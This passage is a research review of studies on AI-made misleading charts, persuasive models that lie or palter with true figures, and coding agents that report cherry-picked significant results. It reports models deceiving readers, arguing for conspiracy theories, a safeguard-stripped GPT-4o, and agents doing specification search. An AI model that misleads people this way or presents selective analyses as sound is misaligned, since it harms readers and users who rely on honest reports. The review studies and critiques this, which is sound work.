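Language models can make a sound chart misleading when told to, and both people and other models make more mistakes when reading the redesigned charts. In its main experiment, *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) found that these charts lowered the accuracy of 19 vision-language models by an average of 17.2 percentage points. But misleading design changes picked at random lowered accuracy nearly as much in the one model tested with them, so having a model choose the changes probably added little. Models also draw flawed charts for people who want an honest one, often because they rely on software defaults or make decisions about the data without mentioning them.

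### Changing the design but not the data

In ChartAttack, a language model receives a chart specification (a text file with the chart's data and formatting), a question about the chart and the correct answer. It picks misleaders that suit the chart, applies each one with as few formatting changes as it can, and predicts the wrong answer each should produce. A plotting program then draws the charts. For the bicycle chart, the model might receive the sales figures of 50 and 55, the question of how much sales rose, and the answer, 10%. It could then start the axis at 45 and predict that readers will answer 100%.

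Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues chose 11 misleaders from the 74 types catalogued by Lo and colleagues and applied them to bar and line charts. They chose ones that leave the data in the specification unchanged, so a careful reader can still find the right answer. This excludes cherry-picking, which removes data. Misrepresentation, one of the 11, is a borderline case because it draws bars out of proportion to the correct values printed on them.

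Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, two openly available coding models, redesigned the charts. Their instructions described each permitted misleader and how to apply it. For bar charts, the instructions also included five worked examples similar to each chart.

The examples came from AttackViz, a dataset the team built. A script applied the misleaders to charts of real data from an older benchmark, PlotQA, and three vision-language models answered questions about the sound and misleading versions. The team kept a misleading chart only if most of the models answered correctly on the sound version and gave similar wrong answers on the misleading one. Of the 139,095 candidates, 17.9% passed. AttackViz also has test charts from two other benchmarks, ChartQA and ChartX.

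### Loss of accuracy and deception rate

The simpler measure of harm is how far a model's accuracy falls between the sound charts and the misleading ones. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. This measure does not show whether a model made the intended mistake or some other one, so the team added a deception rate:

deception rate = *D* / *R*

Here *R* is the number of questions the model answers correctly with the sound chart, and *D* is the number of those for which it gives the intended wrong answer with the misleading chart. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with sound charts and 50 right with misleading ones, its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. If 7 of its 70 correct answers changed to the intended wrong answer, its deception rate is 10%.

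On the PlotQA charts, the deception rate averaged 11.2%. Answers that were already wrong changed to the intended error only 1.7% of the time. Of the new errors, 29.5% were the intended ones, so the charts caused other mistakes more often.

The average loss was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 11.5 points for ChartQA and 12.3 for ChartX. Their deception rates, 11.7% and 14.9%, are probably too high. On ChartQA, the intended errors made up only 11.3% of the new errors. If they also made up 11.7% of the originally correct answers, the models would have lost more correct answers than they had. The 5% tolerance may be the cause, because a model that answers correctly both times also counts as deceived if the intended wrong answer is within 5% of the right one. The team found this problem in 4.6% of the wrong answers recorded in AttackViz for ChartQA but only 0.7% of those for PlotQA, so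 PlotQA's 11.2% is more trustworthy.

Models that read sound charts well lost the most accuracy on misleading ones, because they had more correct answers to lose. The older LLaVA-1.6 models scored 28% to 44% on sound charts and lost 4 to 10 points. A middle group, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 12 to 21 points. The most accurate models, including InternVL-3.5-38B, scored 80% to 86% on sound charts and lost 22 to 27 points.

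The misleaders differed greatly in their effects. These are the averages on the PlotQA charts for eight of them:

| Misleader | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too many values stacked in one bar | 41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D effect | 30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 | 15.6% |
| Misrepresentation | 18.8 | 9.6% |
| Unsuitable logarithmic scale | 18.8 | 6.9% |
| Unsuitable line chart | 9.0 | 6.5% |
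| Dual axis | 1.4 | 10.9% |
| Poor choice of colours | −0.4 | 1.2% |

The 3D effect seems to make values hard to read more than it leads models to a particular wrong answer. On ChartX, it lowered the models' accuracy by 61.4 points, but its deception rate was only 5.0%. An inverted axis lowered accuracy less on PlotQA but produced the intended error more often, which fits the earlier finding that models read such charts as if the axis were normal.

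Truncated axes had only a modest effect on ChartQA and ChartX. When the team built AttackViz, truncation did not lower the average accuracy of its three models before the team selected charts. Truncated axes can still mislead, because they mainly affect how large a difference looks, as Correll and colleagues found with people. The questions in these tests have exact answers, which a reader can often get from the axis labels.

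Combining misleaders did not necessarily make a chart more harmful. In a small trial with InternVL-3.5-14B, a 3D effect reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.6%, whether or not it was combined with misrepresentation.

### The effect on people

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also recruited 48 people online and split them into two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about 25 sound charts. The control group scored 85.2% and the other group 88.3%, so they began with similar skill. Each group then saw 30 more charts. The control group again saw sound charts and scored 88.3%, while the other group saw ChartAttack's misleading charts and scored 71.9%. The odds of a correct answer were about 73% lower with the misleading charts, after adjusting for first-round scores, education, chart type and misleader.

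This 16.4-point gap is much smaller than the drop of about 40 points between sound and misleading charts in CALVI, the test designed for people. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions. Participants in the ChartAttack study only had to give a number or a single word, and the team recommended spending about a minute on each chart. People who scroll past a chart in a news feed probably look less carefully. The study measured only accuracy, so it does not show how often people gave the wrong answer that the chart was designed to produce.

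### How much the model adds

To test how much the generating model's choice of misleaders mattered, the team made a second set of charts with randomly chosen misleaders. Each chart received as many misleaders as ChartAttack had chosen for it, applied under the same rules. InternVL-3.5-14B's score fell 25.3 points on ChartAttack's charts and 22.7 points, about 90% as much, on the random ones.

One reason is that many misleaders involve few choices. A 3D effect is either on or off, so both methods often drew the same chart. The model's choices helped mainly when it had to set a number, such as where a truncated axis starts.

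The deception rate for InternVL-3.5-14B was 13.2%, but the random charts had no intended answer, so they provide no baseline for that figure. Some of those errors may have little to do with the model's planning, because anyone who reads an inverted axis as a normal one will get the same predictable wrong answer, no matter who inverted it or why.

The selection of charts probably inflates the losses too. ChartAttack redesigned charts from AttackViz, which includes a question only if at least one misleader had already caused at least two of the three filtering models to answer it wrong. Before that selection, the script's misleaders had reduced those models' accuracy by only 10.4 points, from 63.4% to 53.0%. ChartAttack's 17.2-point loss comes from different models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the average loss on ordinary charts would probably be below 17.2 points.

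The experiment shows that two modest code models could follow detailed instructions to make a chart misleading, but it provides little evidence about whether a commercial chatbot would do so. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues call their method a jailbreak, the usual term for a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, but they did not test whether any model refused. Refusal would also offer limited protection, since anyone can change an axis by hand. The greater risk is that someone could use a model to redesign thousands of charts with little effort. The experiment also does not show what a model does when told to persuade, because the instruction was explicitly to mislead.

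### A warning and extra training

The team added a warning to the generating model's prompt, instructing it to treat any attempt to distort a chart as an attack and to keep both the chart and the answer faithful to the data. With or without the warning, the models successfully applied the distortions in 98.8% of cases for line charts, 90.1% for vertical bar charts and 72.7% for horizontal ones. The rest of the prompt still asked for misleading charts, so this tested whether a general warning could override a direct instruction. It does not show how a model would respond to a warning when the user's request is ambiguous.

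The team also trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on AttackViz to make it harder to mislead. Its accuracy on the PlotQA part of the test set rose from 41.7% to 52.2%, with gains for every misleader. The largest gains were for unsuitable axis ranges, from 13.9% to 62.7%, and truncated axes, from 25.8% to 68.9%.

These gains did not carry over to charts from other sources. On ChartX, the trained model did worse with nine of the ten misleaders tested, and its accuracy on truncated axes fell from 66.7% to 44.4%. It also got worse at reading sound charts:

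| Source of sound charts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| ChartQA | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| ChartX | 94.5% | 70.6% |

Most charts people see are probably sound, so a model trained this way would make more mistakes overall. Having models answer from an extracted table, one of the fixes tested earlier, also lowered some models' accuracy on sound charts.

### Flawed charts that nobody asked for

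In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people without training use ChatGPT to make charts from a table of films or cars. The tasks were ordinary, such as showing a film investor which genres tend to perform better. Over 60 sessions, ChatGPT drew 178 charts with an average of 1.89 design flaws each. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that did not suit the subject, such as amounts of money in scientific notation (68), and truncated axes (50).

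Most of these flaws probably did not mislead anyone, since missing units and awkward labels mainly make a chart harder to read. The count of truncated axes is more relevant, but data on cars and films suit scatterplots and line charts, where starting an axis above zero is often reasonable.

More seriously, ChatGPT made decisions about the data without mentioning them. Two participants asked about film budgets and earnings over time and received line charts that were nearly identical in design but showed opposite trends. One chart used the yearly average per film and the other used the yearly total. Both can be correct. For example, if a studio makes two films that earn 10 million each in one year and five that earn 6 million each in the next, the average falls by 40% while the total rises by 50%. A reader who sees only one chart and isn't told about the choice may draw a conclusion that the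 other chart would contradict.

Lee and colleagues judged 42 of ChatGPT's 178 charts to be unusable or nearly so, but ChatGPT did not identify any of them as faulty. In 30 cases it suggested an optional improvement. Participants tried to check the data or calculations themselves only three times in 60 sessions. They wrote down 11 incorrect conclusions. None were copied from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts that the researchers had marked as poorly designed or hard to read.

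In 17 of the sessions, participants asked ChatGPT to make a pattern stand out, such as the differences between regions. Such requests could easily lead a model to exaggerate, but these sessions did no worse than the others on most measures of chart quality. Lee and colleagues therefore treat exaggeration as a risk they have not demonstrated.

The team then gave the opening prompt of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 flaws and Claude's 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's charts from the same prompts. However, Claude often left out data points without saying so. Some omissions were probably sensible, such as cars listed with 0 horsepower. Elsewhere, a scatterplot was visibly missing much of its data, apparently to emphasise differences between regions. Gemini also left out some film genres without explaining why.

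Omitting data to make a pattern clearer has the same effect as cherry-picking, and a count of design flaws like the one above would not reveal the omission.

### Defaults and design guidance

Models sometimes truncate an axis because the plotting software does so by default. In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to answer 25 questions by charting data from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch national statistics office. A common flaw was a vertical axis that did not start at zero, which made small changes look large. The researchers attribute some of the faults to the default settings of plotting libraries. Matplotlib, for instance, normally starts the axis at zero for bars but fits it closely to the data for lines, so a model that leaves those settings unchanged will draw many truncated line charts.

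The models rarely followed good design practice without guidance, but their design scores improved markedly when the prompt explained it. Results were best in a version of the system that let the model run its code, look at the chart and revise it. Finding and preparing the right data was a bigger problem than design, and charting the wrong table can mislead readers more than poor design can. In the simpler version of the system, a separate search program picked the data table, and its first choice was correct for only 36% of the questions.

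Earlier work suggests that models know a fair amount about design but do not always apply it well. *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Advice on Your Visualization Design?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human replies on a forum for chart makers. ChatGPT quickly suggested many design options but was weaker at taking the context into account. *DracoGPT* (Wang, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models choose between scatterplot designs and complete unfinished ones. The models' preferences differed substantially from those that experiments on human readers support. Both studies examined how well a design works rather than whether it misleads, and the models they tested are now old.

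Having a model review its own charts helps only if it checks for the right problems. *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (2026) had an AI agent rate deliberately flawed charts on standard scales for beauty and readability, without telling it to look for errors. The agent often gave them high scores. Neither scale measures whether a chart is honest, so the high scores are not entirely surprising, but a user who asks a model for a "clear and attractive" chart leaves out honesty too. In *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, the agents also often produced plausible charts but frequently failed to check that they were faithful to the data.

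### Bars and bubbles of the wrong size

Image generators often draw data out of proportion. When a language model writes plotting code, the plotting software calculates the size of each bar from the data, but an image generator has to draw each bar or bubble at the right size itself. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten image generators 600 descriptions of infographics, each with its data, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the results. Gemini's scores correlated strongly with those of human experts.

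| Image generator | Checks where sizes matched the data | Infographics with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobanana-Pro | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 48% | 12% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Average of all ten | 26% | 7% |

Nobody had told these generators to mislead. The checks record whether the sizes match the data but not whether the errors favour a particular conclusion, so they show inaccuracy rather than bias. Either can mislead a reader, particularly when a wrong infographic looks professional. That can happen because the generators were much better at titles and decoration than at data. Mis-sized shapes were also the most common flaw in Misviz, the benchmark of real charts, so people often make this mistake too.

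OpenAI made the same kind of mistake when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Analytics Insight reported that one chart had bars of the same height for o3, which scored 69.1, and GPT-4o, which scored 30.8. In a second chart, about how often models behaved deceptively, the bar for 50.0% was shorter than the bar for 47.4%, according to The Verge's *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing*. OpenAI later corrected the 50.0% to 16.5%, so only the first chart combined correct numbers with misleading bars.

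The Verge could not establish whether GPT-5 had made the faulty charts in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed human error and said staff "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

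## When told to persuade, do models mislead with true figures?

Language models that try to persuade people usually mix accurate claims with false ones, and researchers have rarely recorded them misleading anyone with true statements alone. But most of the experiments allowed the models to lie. When researchers told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it still raised people's belief in them, but less than half as much as it did without that restriction.

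ChartAttack instructed its models to mislead, but a model asked to persuade can do so honestly by presenting good evidence. It can also invent evidence or quote true figures that give a wrong impression. The persuasion experiments measure invented evidence much better than they measure the misleading use of true figures.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

The largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models. The model argued for one side of one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

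The models received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can", and others suggested a method, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to count the factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The average correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. The researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations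 may explain part of this relationship.

To measure accuracy, a model with web search rated each of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
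|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive earlier conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use invented information instead of just information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

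The pattern does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people, because the number of accurate claims rose too. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about 2 to about 10 per conversation, and accurate ones from fewer than 8 to about 16.

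Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy.

They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

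The rating model judged each claim only for accuracy, so the number of accurate claims that were misleading is unknown. For example, if yearly sales were 14, 9, 10, 11 and 13, a claim that sales rose 44% in three years would get full marks, even though it leaves out the earlier fall from 14 to 9.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories without lying

A more direct test is to forbid a persuasive model from lying and measure how persuasive it remains. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, did this with GPT-4o and 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, and exchanged up to ten messages with the model. The model argued for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the rest.

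The first of the three experiments used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards. The second used the ordinary version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third used the ordinary version with an added instruction to use every persuasive tool available "without lying or inventing evidence". A model from the search company Perplexity rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100.

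| Model and instruction | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Ordinary model, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Ordinary model, lying forbidden | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The ordinary model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the retrained one, so OpenAI's own safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this. The instruction not to lie cut the gain in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8 when the model argued for a theory, but made no significant difference when it argued against one.

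Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as prompted. Participants in those conversations ended up believing it 14.4 points less. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but then argued against it as it set out the facts.

The rest of the fall came from weaker arguments. If *x* is the average change in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, then

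0.854*x* + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8

which gives an *x* of about 8. The paper describes this as a 67% reduction from the second experiment, but 8 is about two thirds of 11.9, so 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained. A reduction of 67% would leave 3.9 points, which is less than the overall average of 4.8. That cannot be right, because the overall average also includes the conversations that lowered belief. Roughly half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.8 therefore came from the model arguing the other side, and half from its arguments becoming less convincing.

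Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering. They suggest that the model picked suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. They inferred this from the high accuracy ratings and did not count how many of the true claims were misleading.

An average accuracy of 90 allows for some false claims, but these probably do not explain the whole effect. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. A harder problem is that participants chose the theories themselves. Some conspiracy theories are true, as the researchers note, and others contain some truth, so accurate evidence may give a person good reason to believe one a little more. The 8 points are therefore an upper limit on what paltering achieved in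 the conversations where the model argued as told.

The researchers also conclude that GPT-4o knew which of its claims were false, because it dropped them when told to. This is probably right for many of the claims, but a model can also raise its accuracy score by making vaguer or safer claims, without knowing that the earlier ones were false.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the model had misled them and talked to a second model that corrected its claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. It also fell considerably in the third experiment, where there were few false claims to correct. Correcting people by supplying missing context can therefore work too, although some of the fall may have come from people learning that they had been in a test.

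### How often do persuaders mislead without lying?

Only one of these experiments tried to count misleading statements separately from false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and general knowledge. Participants then discussed five of these with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

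The research was mainly about trust. People who never learned the correct answers were at least as likely to follow a model that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations, 614 of which involved a human adviser.

| Adviser | Conversations with a false statement | Conversations with a misleading statement |
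|---|---|---|
| Models, all conversations | 51% | 37% |
| Humans, all conversations | 49% | 25% |
| Models arguing for the wrong answer | 94% | 68% |
| Models arguing for the right answer | 7% | 5% |

Jones and colleagues examined whether persuaders would mislead with true statements instead of lying, and found that they almost never did. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4%, contained a misleading statement but no false one. This figure combines models and humans, but even if all 51 conversations were with models, they would make up less than 2% of the models' total.

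However, the experiment's design made it very difficult for the model to mislead using only true statements. The prompt allowed the model to lie, which gave it no reason to avoid false statements. Repeating the assigned answer when it was wrong also counted as a false statement, and an adviser can hardly avoid repeating an answer when trying to get someone to choose it.

One question was whether sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. They do not. An adviser is paltering if they truthfully say that the Earth's rotation deflects moving water in opposite directions but leave out that the effect is negligible in a sink. If the adviser also says the answer is "true", the conversation counts as containing a false statement.

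The label for misleading statements was also broader than paltering. It covered true but irrelevant facts and missing context, as well as remarks such as "That's a common misconception" and "You should pick B!" when B was wrong. So the 37% does not measure how often models misused true facts, let alone true figures.

People also disagreed about which statements were misleading. Two of the researchers independently labelled 140 of the conversations, and the paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

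κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *p* is the share of conversations on which the two raters agreed and *e* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.76 for false statements but only 0.36 for misleading ones, the lowest of the 14 labels. All 140 conversations were with GPT-4.5, so nobody checked how well the labels worked for GPT-5 or for human advisers.

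When a model disagreed with the participant, its odds of persuading the participant were 1.58 times as high if the conversation contained a misleading statement, after adjusting for the other tactics. For a model that succeeded 70% of the time without such statements, that would mean succeeding about 79% of the time with them. But the link disappeared in an analysis of only the adviser's opening message, where flattery was the only tactic that predicted success. Some of the misleading statements may therefore have been a response to participants who were already changing their minds, since an adviser might naturally say "pick B" at that point.

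When arguing for wrong answers to the same questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66%. Both made false statements in about 96%, so the newer model's additional misleading statements did not replace false ones.

Models also stated false figures when arguing for the correct answer, apparently by mistake. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly said Mount Everest would be around 0.15 mm high on a ball 57 mm wide, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Human advisers arguing for the correct answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

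### A true figure without its condition

*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model misleading with a real-looking figure. A model debating whether shops should be allowed to sell cultured meat cited a scientific study for an 82–87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions, but did not mention that such cuts are not yet technically feasible. If the study does give that figure, a reader who looks it up will confirm the number but still have a false idea of what cultured meat can do now.

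Yeo and colleagues collected 3,360 short arguments by 20 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, all written under instructions that allowed deception. Experts sorted the deceptive techniques into eight strategies. They also classified each as falsification (presenting something false), concealment (leaving something out) or equivocation (being ambiguous or evasive).

| Strategy | What the model does | Distortion |
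|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or shows only part of the data | Falsification |
| Authority misuse | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context | Falsification |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps a claim vague and challenges others to disprove it | Concealment |
| Appeal to social norms | Argues from what most people believe or do | Concealment |
| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises do not support | Equivocation |
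| Topic manipulation | Attacks opponents or a distorted version of their view | Equivocation |
| Emotional manipulation | Appeals to feelings such as fear, pity or hope | Equivocation |
| Manipulative framing | Steers the reader with loaded words and metaphors | Equivocation |

The cultured-meat argument fits best under information manipulation, a category that covers both invented facts and selective use of real ones. In the taxonomy, this counts as falsification, although leaving out a condition is closer to concealment.

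The team then had Claude Sonnet 4 write messages of 250 to 300 words, each using one strategy, and showed them to 602 people. Each participant read ten messages, five supporting their existing opinion and five opposing it. A message counted as successful if the reader's opinion moved at all in the intended direction. One group read only factual messages.

Information manipulation worked best. It succeeded 69.7% of the time when the message opposed the reader's opinion and 35.2% of the time when the message supported it. Uncertainty exploitation succeeded 57.3% and 28.2% of the time, respectively. Both strategies shifted the opinions of opposed readers significantly more than factual messages did. Both had less effect on readers who knew more about the subject.

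These success rates do not show how well true but selective figures persuade, because the most successful strategy also covers invented ones. Interviews with ten more participants give a hint. One of them read an argument for banning petrol cars that cited an invented cut of over 90% in toxic pollutants. This person doubted the numbers but found the argument plausible, and moved from strong opposition to a neutral position. Another called a statistic "too absurdly high" but thought the argument could be right without it. If a plausible story can persuade readers who distrust its figures, a true figure in the same story should work at least as well, though the researchers did not test this.

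### Invented statistics

Inventing a statistic is easier than finding a true one that misleads in the right direction. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as space tourism and social media moderation. In some debates, they prompted the model to use realistic statistics with sources, and to invent them if no real ones existed. They found it straightforward to get convincing but false statistics from the model this way.

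The most persuasive version divided the work among three copies of the model. One suggested how to tailor the argument to the participant's age, job and personality, another supplied statistics, and a third wrote the reply. Participants changed their opinion in the intended direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% after reading an argument written by a person.

With 33 participants, that is a difference of about six people. Only one of the two conditions involved a conversation, personal details and statistics that may have been invented, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much any invented statistics contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated this better in their test with Llama 3.1 405B, where telling the model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

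### Is paltering the default?

The high rate of false statements in these experiments suggests that a model told to persuade does not naturally keep to the truth. But most of the prompts allowed lying or even asked for it, as this table shows:

| Experiment | What the prompt said about lying | Accuracy of what the models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing in the basic prompt | 81% of all claims accurate |
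| Costello and colleagues, first two experiments | Allowed it | Average of 70 and 77 out of 100 when arguing for a conspiracy theory |
| Costello and colleagues, third experiment | Forbade it | Average of 90 out of 100 when arguing for a conspiracy theory |
| Jones and colleagues | Allowed it | A false statement in 94% of the models' conversations when arguing for a wrong answer |
| Timm and colleagues | Allowed invented statistics in some debates | Not measured |
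| Yeo and colleagues | Asked for deception, except in the factual messages | Not measured |

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best guide to what models do without such permission. Their models argued for ordinary political positions, and about one claim in five was inaccurate. Some of these claims were surely mistakes rather than lies, but pure paltering, which uses only true statements, still does not seem to be the models' default.

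Models may still often mix misleading true statements with falsehoods. When models argued for a wrong answer in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most conversations contained both false and misleading statements. In all three experiments by Costello and colleagues, including those where the model was free to lie, most of the claims for conspiracy theories were accurate. An accurate claim in support of a false theory is often misleading, so GPT-4o was probably misleading people with true claims before anyone told it not to lie.

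### Does a ban on lying lead to more paltering?

A ban on falsehoods could push a model towards paltering, using true but misleading statements instead, or it could make the model less persuasive by taking away some of its arguments. The results for GPT-4o favour the second explanation. If the model could have replaced its false claims with equally convincing true ones, belief in the conspiracy theories would still have risen by about 12 points, as it did without the ban. Instead it rose by 4.8 points overall, and by about 8 when the model argued as instructed.

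The model may still have substituted some misleading true statements for false ones. To detect this, someone would have to count the misleading true statements with and without the ban, which Costello and colleagues did not do. They describe the paltering as another way to mislead that the model found when it could not lie. But the data fit equally well if the model paltered just as much without the ban, and the ban removed only its false claims.

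A ban on false statements would probably reduce a model's persuasiveness less on subjects other than conspiracy theories. There are few good true arguments for most conspiracy theories, and in some conversations the accurate facts led GPT-4o to argue against the theory. On a disputed policy or a company's results, there are usually true figures that favour each side. The ban would still allow a manager to write, truthfully, "up 44% in three years" and leave out the higher first year.

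The instruction to GPT-4o forbade only lies and invented evidence, and asked it to use every other means of persuasion. None of these experiments included a prompt that also told the persuader not to leave out facts that would change the listener's conclusion.

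## Do models that analyse data report only the flattering result?

Language models that analyse data often report the most impressive result they can find when a user asks for a compelling one, even if the data contain no real effect. But they refuse some explicit requests for a favourable result, and the same model can report results very selectively in one task and not at all selectively in another. A model arguing in a conversation chooses which facts to mention, but one analysing data also chooses which figures to calculate, so its choice can mislead even when every figure is correct.

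Most of the experiments use coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write programs and run them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

### How a correct p-value misleads

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, a correctly calculated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive.

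This holds only if the analyst picks the test without looking at the results. Suppose a training programme has no effect on anything, and an analyst tests it on 15 unrelated outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.54

Specification search means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the one whose result looks best. Suppose an analyst tests 15 unrelated outcomes and reports only the one that is significant at the 5% level. Its p-value is correct for that one test, but readers will think they are looking at a 1-in-20 coincidence, when at least one significant result was more likely than not even if there were no real effects. This resembles cherry-picking in a chart, because readers would need to know about the 14 omitted tests. The analyst can also vary the age group, follow-up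 date or control variables, so the number of possible tests soon runs into the hundreds.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often agents report such false findings. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants each. The data covered nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, at 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the control variables. They told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

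The last column of this table shows how many independent tests an analyst would have to run, reporting only the best result, to match each rate.

| Agent | Share of trials with a significant finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the results would have scored about 5%. The agents ran far more tests than the last column suggests, but tests on the same participants overlap heavily, so each new one adds less than an independent test would.

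Gunsilius and colleagues found a similar result with data from three published studies. In two of them, they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they added an imaginary treatment, so any effect the agent found would be false. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 such datasets.

The prompt asked for one compelling finding, which invited the agents to search for one. A human analyst given the same request might also have led with a significant result. Because the experiment had no human comparison, it shows how agents respond to a fairly ordinary request, but not that they are worse than people.

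### Correcting a p-value by running the agent again

Nobody can make a human analyst forget the data and start afresh, but a researcher can reset an agent and run it on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, *u*.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's finished program on each. This gives a p-value for the same analysis in every subsample.
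3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is *u* or lower, and unfavourable ones, where it is higher.
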